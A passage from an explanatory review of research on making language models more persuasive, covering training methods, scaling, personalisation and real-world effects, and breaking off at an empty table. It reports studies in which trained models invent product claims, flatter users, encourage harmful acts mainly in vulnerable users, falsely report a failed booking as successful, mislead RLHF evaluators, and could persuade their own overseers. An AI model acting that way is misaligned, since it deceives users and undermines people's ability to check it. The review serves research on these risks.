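Simulated listeners also reduce the role of luck. A developer can show one message to 20 of them and average their answers, or replay the same conversation with a different reply, which is hard to do with people. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the simulated listeners share, and the persuader can learn to exploit it, just as it can with a reward model. Training on a proxy can therefore improve a model's score on that proxy without making it much more persuasive to people.

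### Reinforcement learning with a simulated listener

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one model to persuade another. The persuader was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and the listener was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, whose parameters stayed fixed during training. The listener rated its support for a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the persuader was rewarded for raising that rating. The roughly 2,700 training examples came from Anthropic's persuasion dataset, r/ChangeMyView and two collections of online debates.

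The design draws on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. It describes how someone can influence a perfectly rational listener just by choosing what information she gets. Suppose a councillor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new railway would pay for itself, and will vote for it if that chance reaches 50 per cent. A perfectly accurate study would win her vote 30 per cent of the time. But the railway company could commission a study that always gives a good result if the railway would pay for itself, and also does so three times in seven if it wouldn't. A good result then comes up 60 per cent of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) and raises her estimate to 50 per cent. The company wins her vote twice as often, even though she knows how the study works.

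Her average belief is still 30 per cent, because a bad result now lowers her estimate to zero. The theory is therefore about influencing decisions, and a rational listener's beliefs would not move towards the persuader on average. Cheng and You's listener is a language model reading free text, so their results show how far a persuader can move that model, not an ideal reasoner.

The table shows the average rise in the listener's rating after three rounds of persuasion. Cheng and You trained the persuader with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, so some cells contain a range.

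| Listener | Untrained persuader | Trained persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.58–1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86–0.87 |

With the listener used in training, the gain was 0.17 on the 1-to-7 scale, or about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The persuader also did better with the two listeners not used in training, so it hadn't only learned what works on one model. With a single message instead of three rounds, training added almost nothing when the listener was Llama (from −0.01 to 0.03).

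A developer could have gained more by choosing a larger model. Without this training, GPT-4o raised the same listener's rating by 0.62 and DeepSeek-R1 by 1.27.

The differences between simulated listeners are larger than the effect of training. The same untrained persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama, so the two models can't both be good stand-ins for the same group of people. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts, and the reviewers' judgements suggested that Llama's changes of view were reasonable in direction and size. But nobody measured whether the trained persuader could change the reviewers' own opinions.

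### Learning from likes

In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues at Adobe (2024) used likes from real people to train a model to write more popular tweets. They collected 180 million tweets from company accounts and extracted 1.57 million pairs. In most types of pair, both tweets came from the same account within 45 days of each other and had a similar meaning, but one had many more likes. This rules out some obvious explanations for the difference, such as one company having more followers than another.

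They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model to predict a tweet's popularity, to write tweets for a given number of likes and to turn the less popular tweet in a pair into the more popular one. It correctly picked the better-liked of two unfamiliar tweets 77 to 81 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was right 52 to 56 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, and GPT-4o 57 to 62 per cent. These are old models now, but the result shows a small model can learn patterns in engagement that a much larger general-purpose model misses.

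The evidence that the trained model could also write better tweets is weaker. Singh and colleagues had another model judge the rewrites, and its ratings imply that the trained model's version would beat GPT-4's about 62 per cent of the time. But they had trained this judge on the same collection of tweets, including the test examples, so the judge and the writer could make the same mistakes about what people like.

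A model that predicts likes perfectly might still be bad at persuading people. People click "like" on a tweet because it is funny or because they already agree with it, and someone whose mind it changed may not click at all. Singh and colleagues call the better-liked tweet more persuasive, but they didn't measure whether it changed readers' minds.

### Winning over simulated customers, voters and users

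El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, each model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on the messages and picked one.

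El and Zou fine-tuned the models to imitate the messages that won the most votes. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the models also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. The comments give a model some idea of which part of a message worked, whereas a vote only shows which message won. In direct contests against models trained only on the winning messages, models trained with text feedback won between 50.2 and 51.6 per cent of the time on average, depending on the task.

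Both versions select successful examples and imitate them, a method that barely helped in the levers study. But the labels here are cleaner, because all 20 simulated people compare two messages about the same product. A message can't win just because it was shown to someone who is easy to persuade.

The next table gives results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged that a message misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

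| Task | Model | Win rate (%) | Misleading messages (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 |

The models became more misleading in five of the six cases, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a model raised the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. The simulated audience had no way to check such details, so a model could win votes by inventing them.

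Some percentages in the abstract make these changes look bigger than they are. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from about 17 misleading posts to 49 out of 1,024. That is a real deterioration, but most posts were still accurate. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The abstract pairs that rise with a 6.3 per cent increase in sales, but the sales are simulated choices and the two figures come from different training methods.

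The side effects also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income, the trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. So competition for approval doesn't always make a model less honest, but it does when the audience rewards false claims it can't detect.

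El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people, asking them which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The figure in the simulation was very close, at 55.9 per cent. This is good evidence that simulated preferences can carry over to people, but only for one model and one task. The participants also didn't buy anything, and choosing the more appealing of two descriptions is different from changing an opinion.

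### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Training can also change how often a model tries to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on about 1,000 factual arguments on harmless topics. The arguments came from the Anthropic dataset that Dalmiere and colleagues also used, with 280 deceptive ones removed. The researchers then tested the model on claims it hadn't seen, without instructing it to persuade. In each test, a simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and another model judged whether Qwen's first reply tried to persuade the user that it was true.

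| Type of claim | Attempts before training (%) | Attempts after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23 | 59 |
| Harmless matters of opinion | 59 | 72 |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25 | 33 |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0 | 4 |
| Controversial issues | 78 | 77 |

Chang and colleagues give the example of a user who doubts that fresh juice tastes better than bottled. The original model replied that this was a thoughtful perspective and discussed both sides, while the fine-tuned model replied that fresh juice was "simply unparalleled". In a more disturbing example, a user condemned kidnapping and torture, and the fine-tuned model replied that such measures might sometimes be necessary.

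These percentages measure how often Qwen tried to persuade, not how often it succeeded. If each attempt moved listeners by 2 points, the increase from 23 to 59 per cent would raise the average shift from about 0.5 to 1.2 points. Dalmiere and colleagues found that training on this dataset made a model's texts more persuasive, but they used a different model and instructed it to persuade. Their result therefore doesn't show whether Qwen's unprompted attempts would work.

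The model may have learned to contradict people rather than to favor conspiracy theories. Every simulated user began by doubting the claim, so a model that simply contradicted users would appear to promote whatever they rejected. Chang and colleagues didn't test users who already believed in the conspiracies, and they didn't count attempts to argue against a claim. They also tested only one model and one persuasion dataset, and no human checked the judge's decisions. Still, a developer who trains a sales assistant on honest arguments has good reason to check how it behaves on other subjects.

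### Why approval rewards agreement

Training on users' approval, unlike training on persuasive arguments, often teaches a model to agree with people instead of contradicting them, a tendency known as sycophancy. People often give a thumbs-up to replies that support what they already think, so the model can get approval without changing anyone's mind.

In the earlier example, 60 of a town's 100 residents oppose closing the high street to cars and 40 support it. A chatbot trained for approval may tell both sides they are right. If this moves everyone 3 points further in the direction they already lean, average support falls by (60 × 3 − 40 × 3) / 100 = 0.6 points. An experiment that measured only the average would find almost no effect, even though the two sides had moved 6 points further apart. A chatbot rewarded for increasing support would instead argue for closure to everyone, including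 people who would dislike it for doing so.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. In simulated therapy chats, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted support for them.

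In that first test, all the therapy users rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore ran another version in which as few as 2 per cent of users did. Background information portrayed these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour mainly in the vulnerable group and to give the others appropriate advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

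Feedback from real users has since made a commercial product sycophantic, though there is no evidence that it produced this kind of targeting. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

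The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company launched it because users rated it well in comparison tests. Those ratings were a poor safeguard because they measured much the same thing as the new reward.

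Approval data is attractive partly because it is plentiful. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand rated a single reply each week, that would produce 500,000 ratings a week, about nine times the number of conversations used for the levers study's reward model. But those ratings would mostly show which replies pleased people, and however many there were, they wouldn't measure how far each person's opinion had moved.

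### When pleasing someone means changing her mind

Training a model for user approval can also reward persuasion when the user's rating depends on what she comes to believe. In one of Williams and colleagues' tests, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. Users couldn't see the error, and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

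Williams and colleagues found a similar effect when users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In this simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. They acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows how a model trained only for approval could learn to steer people towards a particular action.

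People who evaluate a model's answers can also reward it for misleading them. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of. They used reading questions and programming problems, for which they could check the correct answer automatically, and had people judge the models' answers before and after training. The proportion of answers that people approve can be written as

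approval = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

where *c* is the proportion of answers that are correct, *a* is how often people approve a correct answer, and *f* is how often they approve a wrong one. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, approval is 65 per cent. Training could raise it to 75 per cent by making more answers correct, which would require *c* to reach 0.7. It could also do so by increasing *f* to 0.6, with no improvement in the answers at all.

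Wen and colleagues found that RLHF led models to mislead evaluators on both kinds of task. This counts as persuasion here because the evaluator comes to believe that a wrong answer is right. It differs from flattery, since the evaluator may have had no opinion for the model to agree with.

Agreeing with a customer who is already keen on a product could help a seller's chatbot both please her and make the sale. A customer who doubts that she needs the product may also give the chatbot a higher rating if it agrees with her, but it would then lose the sale. Approval ratings are therefore least useful for training a chatbot to persuade doubtful customers.

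### How well do simulated listeners predict people?

A simulated listener has to change its mind roughly as a person would. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulations more realistic by giving the listener an explicit rule for responding to evidence. Their persuasion games used trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A prosecutor revealed evidence in stages, and a language model playing the court decided whether to convict.

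One of their rules, Grether's model, can be written in terms of odds:

new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds)^α

Here the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A perfectly rational listener has α = 1 and β = 1. A listener with β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and one with α above 1 gives too much weight to what she already believed.

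Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 25 per cent chance of being true (odds of 1 to 3), then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If she is rational, her odds rise to 4 to 3, a probability of 57 per cent. If β is 0.5, the evidence only doubles her odds, and her estimate rises to 40 per cent. A simulation that assumed everyone was rational would predict a rise of 32 points for this second listener, whose estimate rises by 15. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models tend to overestimate how rational people are.

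Large models could follow such rules fairly well when a prompt described them, but small models often couldn't. Training reduced the small models' average error by 26.5 per cent when the rules had unfamiliar settings. That error measures how far a model's answer is from the equation's, so a model could score perfectly even if the equation describes people badly.

The results were more modest when compared with real decisions. Cheng and colleagues estimated α and β for judges in 446 court sessions from their verdicts, and had language models decide the cases using those values. For the stronger models, this matched the real verdicts about 4.7 to 9.1 per cent more often than the usual method of telling a model what sort of person to play. The method had an advantage because it used values estimated from the judges' own verdicts. Verdicts in historical trials, where the court heard witnesses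 in person, are also only distantly related to what someone today thinks of a policy after a seven-minute conversation.

The researchers also trained small models to persuade these simulated courts. Models that had practised on several kinds of decision-maker changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than models that had practised only on rational ones, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Practising on a varied audience seems to build more general skills than practising on a uniform one. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether those skills work on real people.

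Other evidence on simulation appears contradictory. El and Zou cite an unpublished 2024 manuscript by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly (0.85) with the measured effects. But Cheng and You point out that when Anthropic's researchers had a model score arguments for persuasiveness, the scores didn't correlate well with human judgements.

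Both findings could be right, because very different things are easier to tell apart than similar ones. If a simulator's predictions correlate at 0.85 with real effects across a wide range of experiments, its errors have a standard deviation about 0.62 times that of the real effects. If those errors stay the same size when it compares candidate replies whose real effects vary only a quarter as much, the correlation falls to 0.25 / √(0.25² + 0.62²), or about 0.37. A simulator that predicts very well which experiment will work could therefore be only a rough guide to which of 12 similar replies a chatbot should send.

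## How much further could more data, larger models or personal information go?

Simulated listeners and approval ratings are cheap, but they only approximate how much a conversation changes a real person's opinion. A developer with enough money could instead measure opinion changes in more conversations, start from a larger model, or tell the model more about each listener. Researchers have measured the effects of model size and personal information, but they know much less about the effect of more data.

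### More labelled conversations

Nobody seems to have published a curve showing how the persuasive effect grows with the number of training conversations, which would be the best evidence of how much more data could help. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues report one training set for each method. Imitation used 9,270 conversations and gained 0.26 points, and the reward model used 56,283 and gained 2.32. We can't draw a curve through these two points because the methods differ as well as the amounts of data.

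The gain from choosing among candidate replies is proportional to the correlation between the reward model's scores and the replies' true effects. A common approximation for how this kind of correlation grows with data is

correlation = √( *ns* / (*ns* + *M*) )

*n* is the number of conversations, *s* is the share of the variation in outcomes due to the persuader's messages, and *M* is roughly how many separate things about persuasion the reward model has to learn. The earlier illustrations used an *s* of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.4. If those values held for 56,283 conversations, *M* would be about 11,800, and more data would have the following effect.

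| Training conversations | Correlation | Gain per reply, best of 12 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 56,283 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 10 times as many | 0.81 | 1.32 |
| 100 times as many | 0.97 | 1.59 |

The first tenfold increase doubles the gain, but the second adds only a fifth. The real curve would probably flatten sooner, because some factors that affect whether a reply works, such as the listener's mood, never appear in the text.

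By the same reasoning, there is a limit to how far more data alone could raise the measured gain of 2.32 points. A perfect reward model would raise it to 5.8 points if the correlation is now 0.4, but only to 2.9 if it is already 0.8. To find out which correlation is closer to the truth, researchers would have to randomly assign different candidate replies to similar listeners. An easier first step would be to retrain the reward model on a quarter and then half of the existing conversations, and see whether its predictions were still improving quickly when it used all of them.

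### Why chatbot logs are not enough

Suppose a company's chatbot has a billion weekly users, twice the number OpenAI gave for ChatGPT in spring 2025. If each user had one conversation a week, the company would collect 56,283 conversations roughly every 34 seconds.

Almost none of the logged conversations would be usable in the same way. A log contains what the user and the chatbot wrote, but not how the user would have rated a policy before and after the conversation. Many conversations are about code or homework and involve no attempt to persuade. When politics comes up, the user has chosen the subject, nobody has randomly assigned the chatbot a side, and there is no control group. A user who writes "good point" may only be polite, and one who stops replying may be convinced, annoyed or busy.

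The company could collect labels by asking users for their opinion before and after one conversation in every thousand. This would give it up to a million labelled conversations a week, about 18 times as many as in the reward model's training set. It would hear only from people willing to answer, and it would still have to randomise which side the chatbot argued. But a large company could solve these problems of experimental design more easily than a university could find a billion users.

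Unlabelled logs might also reduce the amount of labelled data needed. The levers study's reward model also learned to predict the participant's next message, and ordinary logs contain many such messages. A company could train on those first, then on the scarcer opinion ratings. The levers study doesn't show how much this would help.

### Larger models

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models that had received no persuasion training. They measured each model's size by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training. For the open models, this is about 6 × parameters × fragments of training text. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of training text, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

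Across all 17 models, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute (margin of error 1.07 to 2.13). A more flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line, so the gains showed no clear sign of levelling off. But each further gain of this size takes ten times as much compute as the last. The most advanced models in the study had an average effect of 10.6 points. If the straight-line trend holds, the average would be about 12.2 points for models with ten times their compute and 13.8 for models with a hundred times.

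The trend is clearest among the open models, which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way and which gained 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with a margin of error from −1.18 to 1.85, so size may have given them no benefit or as much as it gave the open models.

| Model | Estimated compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect (points) |
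|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 |

Based on the overall trend, Grok-3 should have been 1.7 points more persuasive than either version of GPT-4o, but it was about 0.4 points ahead of the older version and 2.7 points behind the newer one. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one, which is slightly more than the table implies and more than the predicted gain from a hundred times more compute.

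Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains are more likely to come from post-training than from size. That seems right for a company deciding what to invest in next. But the compute figures for commercial models are outsiders' estimates, and comparing a handful of models with different post-training can't show that size has stopped mattering. Results from the open models suggest that size still helps when the training is the same.

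### Did newer models fit the forecast?

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the comparison with debaters and canvassers, provides a rough check on the line. Its experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, and in the first two the AI models had an average effect of 13.9 points. That is 3.3 points more than the earlier 10.6, which looks like the gain the line predicts for a hundred times more compute.

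Most of the difference probably comes from the prompt. The 10.6 points is an average over eight strategies, whereas all the newer models used the information prompt. The four commercial models in the table above averaged about 13.3 points with that prompt, so improvements in the models themselves would account for only the remaining 0.6 points.

Even this comparison is loose. The newer experiments used longer conversations, on ten issues that the debaters picked because they expected to argue them well. One of the six models was a version of GPT-4o, but we don't have reliable compute figures for the other five, so we can't test the slope of the line. Still, we see no sign of a sudden jump in the results.

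Using the same prompt for every model may have held some of them back. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven commercial models on a total of 19,145 participants in August and November 2025. The chatbots argued about either a $15 federal minimum wage or whether immigrants living in the United States illegally should pay the same lower college fees as state residents. In November, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view.

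The table shows how much the November chatbots changed the percentage of people who supported the policy, compared with a control group. These are changes in the share of people, so they aren't comparable with points on an opinion scale.

| Model | Plain instruction to persuade | Information prompt | Both prompts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
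| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 had the largest effect of all with the plain instruction and almost the smallest with the information prompt. GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in August. The best prompt for the models of early 2025 is not the best for every later model, and the 13.9-point average might have been higher with the best prompt for each model.

Chen and colleagues argue that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. In August, chatbots moved support for lower college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. In an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5, the same three researchers and others had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. The newer result suggests progress, but the two results come from separate experiments.

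Grok 4 was tested in both August and November, so it provides a baseline for comparing the two Claude versions. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 percentage points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. Each estimate has a standard error of more than a point, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the August chatbots argued only one side of the issue. Even a real increase wouldn't show that model size was the cause, because developers also change the post-training between versions.

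### Personal information about the listener

Personalisation means giving the model facts about the listener so that it can adapt its arguments. Two well-known results on personalisation seem to conflict. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, the study found that GPT-4 with personal information had a 64.4 per cent success rate, and its odds of persuading were 81.2 per cent higher than those of human opponents without such information.

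These seem to be two ways of stating one result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4 per cent. If so, the success rate is how often GPT-4 did better than a human opponent, not the percentage of people who changed their minds, and 50 per cent would mean the two were equally persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues convert the odds into a Cohen's *d* of 0.33, which would be about 5 points on a 100-point scale if people's scores had a standard deviation of 15.

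Hackenburg and colleagues found a far smaller benefit in the levers study, 0.43 points on top of an effect of 8.5, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. They tried three methods:

- The prompt included the participant's first rating and written explanation of it.
- Supervised fine-tuning used some conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
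- The reward model received the same information when it scored candidate replies.

No method added more than a point in any round.

The gap is probably mainly because the two figures come from different comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with personal information to AI without it. The 81.2 per cent figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal information to a human without it, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had anyway. That advantage can be large. In the later expert comparison, AI with the information prompt beat ordinary people by 8.2 points.

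Personal information may also be less useful in a conversation than it sounds. After the listener's first reply, even a model that started with no facts about her has some information about her objections. In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 had personal profiles and still did no better than a one-sentence statement, so the information isn't sufficient by itself. Chance could also explain part of the gap between Salvi and colleagues' result and that of the levers study, since Salvi and colleagues' experiment was much smaller.

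### Do different people need different arguments?

Personalisation can only help if different arguments persuade different people and the model can predict which to use. The earlier formula for choosing the best reply applies here too, with a multiplier of about 1.16 if the model picks from five arguments. A gain of 0.43 points therefore means that the correlation between predicted and actual effects, times the standard deviation of the actual effects, is about 0.37. The model might already predict perfectly which argument suits each person, with a standard deviation of only 0.37 points, in which case better information would add nothing. Or the standard deviation might be 2 points and the correlation only about 0.19, because age and party are poor guides to what will persuade someone. Better information that raised the correlation to 0.6 would then increase the gain to about 1.4 points.

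Hackenburg and colleagues think their result supports theories in which people respond to messages in similar ways. The expert comparison fits this view, since AI had a clear advantage over human persuaders in 46 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined. Of 14 characteristics, only the listener's initial opinion and knowledge of the issue clearly affected the size of the advantage. AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This could help a campaign decide whom to approach, but it doesn't show which arguments to use.

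A chatbot with long-term memory could gather much more than nine facts about a user. After months of conversations, it might have a record of which sources she trusts and which arguments she has already rejected. It could also try different approaches and repeat what worked. This would help if the levers study's models had too little information about each listener, but it would add little if people respond to the same arguments in much the same way.

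Memory could also make a chatbot more persuasive by building trust. People may give more weight to advice from a chatbot that has helped them for a year than to the same advice from one they met nine minutes ago. Beth Barnes's scenario of a companion chatbot with as much influence as a romantic partner relies on this kind of relationship. But people who use a chatbot for longer also have more chances to catch it misleading them, and Liu and colleagues found that people followed Claude less after seeing through one of its false arguments. The experiments described so far were too short to show which effect would be stronger over months.

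### The estimate for all methods combined

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, training and personal information. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the effect of each combination they had tested. The prediction for each conversation came from a version trained without that conversation. This reduces the risk of choosing a combination just because its conversations happened to go well.

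They then calculated the actual effect of the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. It was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.5 points, compared with 15.2, according to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. The accepted manuscript gives 26.1, but both versions give the increase over the average as 74.3 per cent, which matches 26.5.

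If opponents began at an average of 25, as in the high street example, a 26.5-point effect would bring them to about 51, so the average opponent would end up undecided rather than converted.

The 15.9-point estimate is based on only 500 conversations, so its margin of error is at least 1.3 points either way, and the figure for opponents is less certain still. The estimate also assumes people take part in the whole conversation, and measures their opinions immediately afterwards. The conversations contained an average of 22.5 fact-checkable claims, 30 per cent of which were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

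Most of the 15.9 points seems to come from the choice of model and prompt. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o already had effects of about 15.5 points, so the reward model and personal information could have added little to the most persuasive combinations. But 15.9 isn't an upper limit, because the estimate doesn't cover training a reward model specifically for a newer chatbot, using it to select among replies from several prompts, or using reinforcement learning.

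### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that human psychology may set a hard limit. They cite the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people are hard to fool because they check what they hear against what they already believe and how much they trust the speaker. This fits Barnes's point about evolution. People have also been persuading one another for far longer than they have been doing advanced mathematics, so a machine may have less room to outdo them at persuasion.

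The results for human persuaders at first seem to suggest a ceiling on persuasion. In the expert comparison, ordinary people had an effect of 4.7 points, elite debaters 8.3, and coached debaters 9.7, so years of competitive debating seem to have added only a few points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated effects for individual persuaders, the largest of which was 9.9 points.

But the AI models moved similar listeners 13.9 points on the same issues, so listeners could be moved further than any of the human persuaders had managed. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, so some of the apparent ceiling was a limit on how much a person can type.

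People's reading speed may be the next limit on persuasion. Across groups of persuaders, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each additional claim added less than the one before. The unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the restricted one (37 versus 12) and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Tripling the number again would mean making about 110 claims. At 294 words per reply, the AI was already writing about 2,000 words in a seven-turn conversation. Three times as much text would take most people around 25 minutes to read, so a model would need better arguments, rather than more of them, to become much more persuasive.

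Even if each conversation can have only a modest effect, chatbots could have a large influence overall because they can talk to so many people. A company could run as many chatbot conversations in an afternoon as a professional canvasser holds in a career, although getting people to take part is harder outside a paid experiment. If a tenth of voters talked to a chatbot and it won over 3% of them, a candidate's share of the vote would rise by 0.3 percentage points, which could decide a very close election but not most others.

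Influence over a few powerful people might matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system with harmful goals could persuade the people responsible for checking it. Some political leaders have gained enormous power with only human persuasive ability, which suggests that an AI wouldn't need to be vastly better than people. But those leaders also had organisations behind them and often a crisis to exploit, and many others with similar talents failed.

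Opponents can also respond, including with their own chatbots. If both sides have similarly persuasive systems, a small technical advantage may not help either for long. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the companies that supply the systems, since they can decide which positions their models argue for.

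## Do effects measured in experiments carry over to ordinary life?

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers recruited people to talk to a chatbot, chose the subject and asked for their opinions a few minutes later. A campaign trying to persuade voters would have none of these advantages. Most of these differences probably make the measured effects larger than they would be in ordinary life, though one may make them smaller.

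### What a paid experiment leaves out

People in an experiment have to pay attention. Participants in the levers study were paid a fixed fee but talked for longer than they had to, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as a sign that the discussion engaged them. But people who join online studies are used to reading and typing for money. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recruited some people through Prolific and others through adverts on Meta. Judging by the transcripts, the Prolific participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those recruited through Meta.

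In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that people who agree to take part in these experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This concern is less convincing for the levers study, where participants signed up before they knew which of hundreds of issues they would get.

Researchers may also choose topics on which people are easy to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues picked their first ten issues partly for moderate public support, so that opinions had room to move in both directions. But they didn't apply this rule to the other 697 issues, which were the only ones used to estimate the 15.9-point effect of the best combination of methods. The choice of topics therefore can't explain the large effects in that study. However, they removed topics about named individuals, and people's views of a famous politician may be firmer than their views of a policy. The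 small shifts in the American election experiment are consistent with this.

Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who has just spent nine minutes hearing the case for a railway can guess which way the researcher wants the slider to move, but someone in the control group who chatted about dogs can't, so subtracting that group's average doesn't remove this effect. The effect is less of a problem when researchers compare two versions of a chatbot, because both groups can guess equally well. It is therefore less likely to have inflated the 2.3 points that the reward model added to the Llama models than the 7.3 points those models started with.

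Politeness can't explain all the measured effects, though. People in the paid quiz followed a chatbot's bad advice even when it cost them money, and people in the donation experiment gave money away.

Almost none of these experiments included an opposing voice. In the election experiments, nobody heard from both candidates' chatbots. Real voters hear from both sides, and may check a surprising claim with a friend. Chen and colleagues cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact in general elections had minimal persuasive effects. None of those campaigns had today's chatbots, but the review shows how little effect persuasion can have in a contested election. Researchers could test the effect of hearing both sides directly by having people talk to both candidates' chatbots in random order and asking for their opinions a week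 later.

Finally, most of the results are stated opinions. David Rand, a senior author of both the levers study and the election experiments, told the news agency AFP that voting intentions aren't the same as votes (reported in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard). Ballots are secret, so researchers can often find out whether an American voted but not for whom.

### How much is left after a month?

If the effect disappeared overnight, a campaign could use it only just before an election. Several teams followed up with their participants to measure how much of the effect remained.

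| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left (%) |
|---|---|---|
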